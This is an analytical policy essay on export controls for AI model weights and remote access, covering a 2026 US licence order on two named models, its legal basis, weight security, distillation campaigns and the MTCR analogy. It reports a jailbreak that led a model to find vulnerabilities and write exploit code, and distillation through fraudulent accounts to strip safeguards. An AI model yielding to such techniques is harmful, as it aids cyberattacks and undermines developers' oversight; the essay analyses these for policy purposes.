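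The department had legally only announced that it would rescind the rule, though ABC News and many others reported that it had already done so. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, later examined the announcement at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. According to GAO, the department explained that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it had finished a formal rulemaking. The law firm Pillsbury notes that GAO treated Kessler's instruction not to enforce the rule differently, finding that it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The finding did not lead BIS to start enforcing the original rule.

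For the next eighteen months, the control list still had an entry for model weights, but officials had orders not to enforce it. The department worked on a replacement for the chip controls and in March 2026 withdrew one draft, on large purchases of chips, as Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports.

BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026 through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the provisions removed with it, including the foreign direct product rule for weights and the exception for companies from listed places. The new rule's main purpose was to stop Chinese companies and others from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in foreign data centres.

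The reason given for the rescission was weak. According to The Vanguard USA, the new rule states that the old one "has never been enforced". Holland & Knight describe the rescission as consistent with the earlier promise not to enforce. The BIS (2026) press release announcing the new rule does not mention model weights. None of these statements contains an argument against controlling weights as such. BIS seems to have removed the entry mainly because it belonged to a chip rule that the administration disliked.

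By the start of December 2026, the United States therefore appeared to have no general export control written for model weights, although ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations. The catch-all controls remained, and BIS could still require a licence for particular models by writing to a single developer, as it had done with Anthropic that June.

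## What happened when the United States required a licence for two named models?

On Friday 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The company had released both models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, especially against requests that could help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

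### Eighteen days in June

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, so the requirement applied at once and to Anthropic alone. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick set no end date, threatened civil and criminal penalties, and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

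American export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco use the models, but not to let a colleague with a green card do so. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, while leaving its other models on.

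Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify some software vulnerabilities. Accounts of the days before the letter differ. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Both could be true if officials made this request without showing Anthropic much of their case.

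After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that he now thought the safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He removed the licence requirement on that model for named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 still required a licence, so the version with fewer safeguards became available again first. This makes some sense, because the government could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public. Oddly, though, Anthropic's foreign engineers could work on Mythos 5 but formally needed a licence for Fable 5, a product built on the same model.

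On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Sources differ on what happened to Mythos 5. S&P Global (2026) describes the outcome as a partial reversal, and National Law Review reported in July that Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. But Lutnick's announcement explicitly ended the licence requirement for both models. Most likely, the legal restriction ended while an informal one continued. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it was still coordinating with the government before giving access to other partners at home and abroad, even though the model no longer needed an export licence. The limit was partly Anthropic's own choice, since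 it had never offered Mythos 5 to the public.

### How serious was the security problem?

Anthropic argued that the reported technique was narrow and revealed nothing special about Fable 5. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and Anthropic reports that every model it tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the technique gave users nothing they could not get from other models. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in this conclusion. The tests also covered only what the technique got Fable 5 to produce, while the order also withheld Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above every other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

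Sacks took a much graver view, saying the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said the government's assessments came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. But Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested its safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

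The government's best argument is that Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, and one hole in those safeguards might be a sign of others. This argument does not depend on the particular vulnerabilities that Amazon found. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the company replies that no tester had found one, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

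Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reports that it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

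Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, provided that the law protected companies from favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. This does not prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility, but outsiders could not rule it out because he published neither his criteria nor his evidence.

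### Two legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in an analysis on Mondaq:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, allows it to require a licence for particular exports when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

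The second provision names particular countries, but the order covered the whole world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person. The department could reply that a Chinese agency can easily open an account in another country. But that is true of most online services, and if it justified a worldwide order, the regulation's list of countries would hardly limit anything.

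The section containing the first provision also requires interagency review and public notice. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had completed both. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none is needed for is-informed letters. This reply answers the question better for the second provision than for the first.

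It is also unclear what item the department was controlling. American export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that other item. The regulations list "models" as a form of technology, but Mayer Brown points out that the word was there by 1996, when the drafters were very unlikely to be thinking of anything like Claude. ECCN 4E091, the unenforced entry for closed weights, would not have solved the problem, because the 2025 rule did not restrict remote access.

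### Is remote access an export?

Anthropic's customers had only remote access to the two models. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had concluded that using software remotely is not an export unless the user also receives the underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

The deemed export rule covers foreigners inside the United States, but it applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not a release. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

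The department could respond that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the Harvard essay draws a good comparison with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If the possibility of laborious copying does not turn object code into a release, it is hard to see why it should turn access to a chatbot into one.

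The House also seems to have doubted that BIS had this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Together with the three BIS opinions, the bill is fairly strong evidence that BIS lacked the power, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has.

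The order had a stronger legal basis for foreign employees who handle the weights, since giving someone the weights probably does release technology. Rozenshtein notes that a control limited to weights would not have covered ordinary users but would have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. This part of the order was therefore also the most likely to delay a fix.

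### When the answer is the export

A government might still have good reason to care about remote access, because a user can get dangerous information from a model without its weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers some of this information. American rules on technical data depend on what the information allows someone to do, so a usable design for a missile guidance system would need a licence whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

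The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the article, tested models from four leading American developers with help from an expert on arms-export rules. The researchers asked about several categories of weapons and other defence equipment. Every model answered plain questions with information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category, and the researchers made no attempt to get round the safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show how much the information would help a weapons programme.

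Export law exempts published information, and models learn largely from published text. The exemption would cover an answer that repeats a textbook, but it might not cover one in which the model combines scattered facts into a new design or works out something no source contains. An answer also does not become published just because anyone can use the model, since the developer sends each answer to only one person.

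The article concludes that the developer is the exporter of any answer that needs a licence, at least when the same company builds and runs a closed model, because that company decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Civil penalties for export violations do not depend on fault, so a developer could be liable even when a user has tricked the model. Compliance would be very difficult because whether an answer needs a licence can depend on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about, and an expert may need hours to classify a single document. A developer that blocked every doubtful subject would make the model much less useful for engineering and research.

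This theory does not justify the June order. Lutnick required a licence for the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items those answers might help someone make. Answers that a model has not yet given also look like the "potential access" that BIS excluded in 2016. The theory would better support a narrower rule requiring developers to keep their models from giving foreigners specified kinds of weapons information. The MTCR's technology controls already work roughly like this, because they cover blueprints and consulting as well as hardware.

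### The lawsuit and Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It employed developers in Canada who lost access when the order took effect. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's argument that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. The company also claimed that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some sanctions.

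No court ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic had restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The department withdrew its order without giving up its claim that remote access can be an export, so it could make the same claim against another developer.

Members of Congress were unhappy about the use of private letters. BIS had used one in April 2025 to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and the only public record was Nvidia's filing to investors. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that officials increasingly made major policy this way instead of through rules that apply equally to everyone. The House members who wrote to Lutnick had asked whether other developers would get similar letters, and whether the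 department had tested every model against the same standard.

The letters also influenced companies that had not received one. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners approved by the government. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. The scheme became largely compulsory in practice after Kessler told the committee that companies which stayed outside it now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

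### The allies' reaction

The order came three days before the G7 leaders met at Evian in France. President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist" (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026). According to National Law Review, he also warned that American AI companies, as well as the countries relying on them, would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight. He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

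Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". He thought the order was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States used AI as a weapon against its traditional allies. Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts support Christakis on intent, since Lutnick singled out no region and Americans lost the models too. But Macron's warning still holds, because a French company that lost Fable 5 overnight had the same problem whatever the motive.

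### How close was this to Category I?

Like Category I, the order applied to every destination. But the MTCR's members publish their thresholds, so a rocket maker can work out in advance whether its product is covered. Neither Anthropic nor its competitors had such a test for their models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a temporary entry on the control list, which would at least let every developer check whether its models were covered.

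The second letter resembled the MTCR's exception for "rare occasions" because the government granted it at its own discretion, to recipients it had chosen. Under the MTCR, however, a foreign government promises not to misuse, copy or pass on the item, whereas in June 2026 the exporter made promises to its own government, about future releases as well as these two models. The recipients were American organisations whose American staff had never needed a licence, so the exemption mostly meant that the organisations no longer had to sort employees by nationality.

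No partner government took part in the order or promised not to undercut it. France and Canada helped write the MTCR's guidelines, and they apply them to their own exports, but they learned about the Anthropic order after Lutnick had sent it.

The MTCR's range test also ignores operational restrictions, whereas the licence requirement depended on safeguards. Lutnick imposed it after somebody found a gap in Fable 5's safeguards and withdrew it after Anthropic closed the gap, although the underlying model had not changed. It is reasonable to consider safeguards when the developer runs the model and can repair them, but not when it hands over the weights.

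The largest difference is between controlling transfer and controlling use. Reddie thinks policymakers increasingly prefer to control use for AI. A government cannot take back a missile it has transferred, so the MTCR's members have to refuse before they know what the buyer will do. With remote access, officials can wait for evidence of a problem and then order the developer to cut people off. But a mistake harms different people in each case. Anthropic's customers lost a service they were already using, with no time to find a replacement, whereas a country that is refused a missile never had it.

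## Can a near-ban hold for something that can be copied, stolen or published?

A company that receives one file of model weights can make as many copies as it has room to store, and running the model doesn't use any of them up, whereas a country that buys ten missiles gets only those ten and has one fewer after each launch.

Copying is also quick. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send the file in a little over 13 minutes, and a version stored at 4 bits per parameter in half that time. The original stays in place, so its owner may not notice that someone has copied it.

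Missiles keep their value longer than model weights. Governments in the 1990s still worried about Scuds designed in the 1950s and 1960s, but few thieves would now want to steal a model that led the field in 2023. Leaked weights give less of an advantage as better models appear, although a model that could help someone make a weapon when it leaked can still do so years later.

### Would the MTCR's assurances survive?

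The recipient of a Category I item accepts limits on using it, copying it, and transferring it or anything derived from it.

With missiles, officials can check much of this by counting. Under the Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme, for example, inspectors compare the serial numbers of some exported weapons with American records. If they find the right missiles in the right bunker, they know that nobody has fired or resold them. An inspector cannot tell from a weights file in the right data centre whether another copy exists elsewhere, or what people have used the model for. To check how it was used, the inspector would need records of users' requests, kept on computers that the recipient controls and could tamper with.

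The promise not to replicate would have to change, because running a model requires copying its weights into the chips' memory, and operators also keep backups and load the same model onto several servers. A workable promise would forbid copies outside a named facility. But copying weights takes minutes and looks like an ordinary backup, whereas replicating a missile takes years of engineering and test flights that other governments can watch.

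Derivatives are harder still. If a recipient fine-tunes a model (trains it a little further for a particular task), most of its weights change only slightly, and an examiner with both files could probably show that one came from the other. If the recipient instead trains a new model on the old one's answers, the new file need not resemble the old one. Governments could write a promise that covers both practices, but they would struggle to prove that a recipient had broken it by training a new model this way.

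The release of Meta's first LLaMA model is an early example of how such promises fail. In 2023 Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta could still refuse new applicants, but by then refusing them achieved very little.

The MTCR also holds the exporting government responsible for the end use. A missile exporter has some influence after the sale, because the buyer may need spare parts and maintenance. Weights need neither, so a government would need some other way to control them after delivery to carry out this duty.

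### Locking the weights in

It could try to do so with a secured data centre, encryption built into the chips, and regular audits. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what the first two might involve. The draft aims to help frontier developers protect their own weights from the most capable governments by 2028 or 2029, but much of it would also suit an exporter worried about a foreign recipient.

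The draft keeps the most sensitive weights in an enclave inside a single building, on a network with no connection to the outside world. The enclave runs only programs that the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed. Its outgoing line is physically too slow to carry off the weights, so larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. At 10 million bits a second, our one-terabyte file would take more than nine days to leave instead of 13 minutes, which gives guards far longer to notice.

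The chips protect the weights from the computers around them. The weights arrive encrypted, and each chip decrypts them internally and encrypts any data it sends out. A secret key built into each chip lets it prove its identity and show which program it is running. An exporter could therefore release the decryption key only to particular chips running an approved program, and refuse to renew it if the recipient broke a promise. Auditors would still have to check that the chips were genuine and that nobody had tampered with them.

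Chips on sale in early 2026 could not do all of this. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to help isolate memory and check code. Manufacturers also don't promise protection against physical attacks. This matters even more for exports than for theft, because a foreign recipient owns the building and has time to take a chip apart. Someone might also leak data by combining several permitted operations, a problem that remains unsolved. Researchers published a design in 2024 that does not require trusting the host processor, but hardware features of this kind take years to develop.

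Even perfect hardware would suit only some buyers. The enclave in the draft is for a developer's internal work and has no outside connection, so a foreign bank could not use it to serve customers. Governments may also dislike depending on an exporter's key. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, President Trump ordered in June 2026 that vendors must get the government's approval before disabling any AI system the American military depends on. France or India could reasonably want the same protection against a shutdown by Washington. A country that wants weights so that nobody can switch its AI off would refuse the lock. Countries willing to accept it might be nearly as happy with remote access.

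### Thieves don't apply for licences

A licence requirement binds only exporters who intend to obey it. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, studied how to protect weights from people who don't. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, says that they identified 38 distinct ways to attack and defined five levels of security. Their terms have become standard:

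- Security Level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders.
- Level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers.
- Level 5 could plausibly stop most of those powers' top-priority operations.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a Level 5 attacker as equivalent to 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of anything public and can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

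Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly Level 3. This rating is the author's judgement, not the result of an audit. The article credits Anthropic with some Level 4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, but it does this through network settings, while Level 4 requires the limit to be built into the hardware.

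Developers have not claimed that their model weights are safe from all governments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's standard at the time, which was to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not states that devise new methods for a particular target. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of developers' security plans, objects that the standard also excluded insiders with access to the systems that process weights. An outsider who hacked such an employee's account would gain the same access, so the exception may cover some outsiders too.

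Several companies have had serious lapses:

- Attack Surface AI recounts that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023.
- In 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.
- In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing.

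None of these is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The group in April could use the model, which is much less serious than having a copy of its weights. But the lack of a confirmed theft is only modestly reassuring, because a spy agency that had copied the weights would have good reason to keep quiet.

A complete long-range missile is hard to steal, so a government that controlled sales controlled most of the ways one could leave the country. Model weights are easier to steal, and a near-ban on exporting them would, if anything, make theft more attractive to countries that were denied them. The ban would therefore also need to require developers to secure their weights at home.

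### Learning from the answers

A competitor can also gain some of a model's abilities without the weights by training its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. Answers that show step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the competitor's model can learn the method as well as the result. The competitor still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from.

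Developers often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. It also appeals to companies with less money for computing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Lawfare reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that others had distilled their models without permission. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to Chinese developers. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba alone of conducting nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts.

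In a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". He complained that the resulting models could look comparable to the originals on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. In a passage quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, he also wrote that distillation let foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols".

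According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum promised that the administration would share information about the campaigns with American developers, help them coordinate, work with them on better defences, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign companies accountable. The memorandum imposed no penalties, but a day earlier a House committee had approved a bill that would publish a list of offenders and allow the president to freeze their assets.

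On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency went further and named six Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, they said distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also alleged that Moonshot AI had used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot can only have used them late in the training, because Fable 5 was available for only three days before July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.

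Some analysts doubt that distillation matters this much. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a frontier model's answers are a very good way to start a new model on reasoning, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* expected DeepSeek's use of Claude to have a negligible effect on its next large model, though it found much heavier use by Moonshot and MiniMax. Before the September advisory, Just Security noted that the public evidence came from the companies complaining about distillation and did not show how much any developer depended on it. The advisory named the American models each company had used, but counting requests does not show how much the answers improved the final product.

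So distillation probably helps competitors catch up faster without giving them all of the original model's capabilities. A near-ban on exporting weights would not prevent it, because a customer who buys answers from a model can use them to train another. By contrast, a country learns little about building rockets from buying a satellite launch.

Developers have so far had limited success in blocking the customers who do this. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested defences that alter a model's answers, for example by paraphrasing them or cutting them short, and found them generally insufficient. Stricter customer checks would help, but Toner (2026), in testimony to a Senate committee, points out that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. Customers can also be hard to identify. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google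 legally supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Council compares this with the spyware trade, where companies set up foreign subsidiaries to get around their own governments' export controls.

### What if the developer gives the weights away?

Both the MTCR and American law exempt information that is already public, and the 2025 American rule exempted published weights. Under a near-ban with the same exemption, a developer would need a licence to send one copy of its weights to a hospital in Brazil, and would probably be refused, but would need no licence to post them online for anyone to download.

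The exemption makes sense for weights that anyone can already download, because refusing a licence for them achieves little. But publishing a model for the first time makes it available to everyone. Governments could therefore keep the exemption for weights already published and still require permission for the first release of a model above some threshold of danger.

Governments might not need to amend the MTCR's exemptions, which cover technology and software. The drafters had no reason to exempt complete systems, because nobody can put a rocket in the public domain. If governments listed weights as a complete system, the exemptions would not obviously apply. It would still be better to settle the question explicitly in the rule than to let it depend on how weights are classified.

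Freedom of speech is one objection to controlling publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also thought the code's capabilities were relevant to the government's interest in regulating it. The argument is weaker for weights than for source code, since nobody can read the numbers and learn the developer's ideas from them. A rule limited to the weights would also leave the developer free to publish a paper explaining how it made the model. Still, requiring official permission before publication is one of the restrictions American courts distrust most, so a developer would have a serious case.

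Researchers have practical reasons to want weights too. With them, they can study a model's internals, repeat an experiment after the developer withdraws the model, and test safety claims without the developer's permission. Many work at universities or in countries that could not afford to train such a model. After the unexplained order of June 2026, they would also have reason to fear how officials might use a power to approve publication.

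However, publishing a model's weights is the most complete transfer possible. It reaches embargoed countries as well as allies, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot fix a dangerous fault in copies others already have. An export control has a very large gap if it blocks a supervised sale to one hospital but permits publication.

For most models, the research benefits seem more important, and the government gains little from reviewing a release that adds nothing dangerous to what people can already download. The case for prior permission is strongest when a model would be the first public one with an ability such as planning serious attacks on computer networks. Officials would have to show this with tests that the developer could challenge, because otherwise the rule could easily grow to cover any powerful model.

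### Missile know-how is intangible too

A supporter of the near-ban might reply that governments already face these problems with missiles. An engineer can email a drawing faster than anyone can send a weights file, and can take years of experience abroad. MTCR members still control drawings, training and consulting.

Those controls have had mixed results. *Intangible Threats* (Montiel, 2025), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes several transfers that the controls failed to prevent. One person sent specialised aeronautics software to a Beijing university with military ties. An American company, 3D Systems, passed sensitive aerospace data to a subsidiary in China. Norway expelled a university professor for sharing knowledge with Chinese researchers that could have helped them develop hypersonic cruise missiles. Montiel describes the Norwegian case as one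 of dozens and calls the MTCR's recommendations on such transfers brief and often ineffective.

These examples come from a short essay by a graduate student. They cannot give a success rate because they include only the transfers that investigators discovered, not those they missed or those that the law deterred. The examples do show that enforcement often comes after the knowledge has been passed on, when the authorities can punish the sender but cannot take the knowledge back from the recipient.

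Montiel proposes adding a third category to the MTCR Annex for expertise. Missile experts would need a licence before sharing controlled knowledge abroad, and companies would have to install software that blocks unauthorised transfers of sensitive documents. The software requirement would suit weights better than the licences would, because weights are large files whose transfer can be monitored, unlike knowledge that people carry in their heads.

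Missile controls can also survive a leak better than controls on model weights. Most people given complete plans for an intercontinental missile could not build one, because they lack the factories, materials and practical experience. The MTCR's equipment controls therefore still slow down a country that has obtained the plans. Someone who steals a model's weights can skip most of the work of building the model and run it on rented chips.

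However, a closed model's weights are easier to guard than missile expertise, which thousands of engineers carry in their heads. A developer can keep its weights in a few buildings, limit how fast data leaves them, and let most of its staff work without a copy. If developers paid for that level of security, a near-ban on closed weights could prevent more leaks than the MTCR's controls on know-how have, but each leak would be much harder to contain.

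## Can a near-ban work when rivals publish models a few months behind?

A developer could guard its weights perfectly and still lose its lead to a competitor that publishes a model just as good. In 2026, American developers' closest competitors were Chinese companies, several of which let anyone download their best models.

### The suppliers in 1987 and now

The MTCR's seven founders were allies that controlled much of what missile programmes needed. Frontier AI has fewer supplier countries, but the two that matter most, the United States and China, are rivals. National Law Review reports that they control roughly 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI development. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which lists 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones. No other country had more than eight.

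If the MTCR's seven founders now agreed not to export frontier weights, six of them would have almost none to withhold, and China, the second-largest supplier, would be outside the agreement. The MTCR had a similar gap in 1987, when the Soviet Union was selling missiles and was not a member. But the Soviet Union had to build every missile it sold, and it chose its customers. A Chinese company that publishes its weights makes them available to everyone at once, including groups that Beijing would never knowingly help.

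### Russia's veto and China's absence

The MTCR's experience after admitting Russia in 1995 suggests that bringing China into an agreement might not solve the problem. *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (Ford, 2022) traces the regime's troubles to Western optimism in the 1990s. Western governments thought Russia was becoming a democracy and hoped membership would draw former communist states closer to them. They kept China out because of its human rights record and its sales to "pariah" governments, not because they saw it as a serious competitor.

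Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state, writes that Russia has used the MTCR's consensus rule to stop the regime from adapting. Members struggle to add new technologies to the control list and to relax controls on old ones that have become common. The evidence for Russia's role is weaker than Ford's language suggests. In support, he quotes a 2020 State Department paper that he also wrote, which blames "foot-dragging by some" members and only hints at which ones.

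Ford prefers the example of COCOM, a committee through which Western allies restricted exports to the communist bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its members needed unanimous consent to export the most sensitive goods, so any one government could block a sale. MTCR members cannot veto one another's sales. Ford recommends forming smaller groups of like-minded governments alongside the existing regimes, and basing controls more on the destination country than on the item. He concedes that COCOM's success may be hard to repeat, because China now develops so much technology itself.

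One of the groups he suggests would control semiconductor technology and include the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Britain. Together they supply technology that China cannot easily replace. A similar group of like-minded countries would have much less leverage over model weights, because China already makes and publishes its own.

Ford thinks rival powers can still cooperate in regimes against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, because none of them wants more countries to have them. Washington and Moscow, for example, drafted the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War. Cooperation is harder on advanced conventional weapons, because each power wants to arm its friends. Ford puts the MTCR mainly in this second group, although he acknowledges in a footnote that its stated target is nuclear delivery.

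Frontier models belong partly in both. The United States and China would both suffer if criminals used a model to attack power grids, but each wants its allies to build their armies and economies on its own models. A shared refusal therefore seems more plausible for a few dangerous abilities than for frontier models in general.

### How far behind are the published models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate that the best published models were an average of four months behind the leading models from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best published model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It re-estimated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted a published model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least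 5% of these trials. This test is generous to published models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the published model's main score to be higher. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

CAISI (2026), the US government's evaluator, found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, and put it about eight months behind, close to OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. Using a method psychologists developed to compare students' exam results, CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. It calculates the model's chance of success as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

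Measured by the same method, an eight-month lag can mean a large difference in capability. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day before V4 Pro, scored 460 points higher. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro only about two months behind. That estimate deserves less weight than CAISI's, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included some that developers could not have trained for. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. It warns, however, that people who test published models through outside hosting companies may get degraded versions, which would make the gap look larger than it is.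 CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on cloud servers it set up for the purpose.

Interconnects argues that a few benchmarks strongly affect CAISI's result. It also criticises CAISI and Epoch for testing coding with simple, standardised tools, whereas developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding programs.

Later models did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares this model, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, an overall lag of about six months. On cyber tasks alone, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

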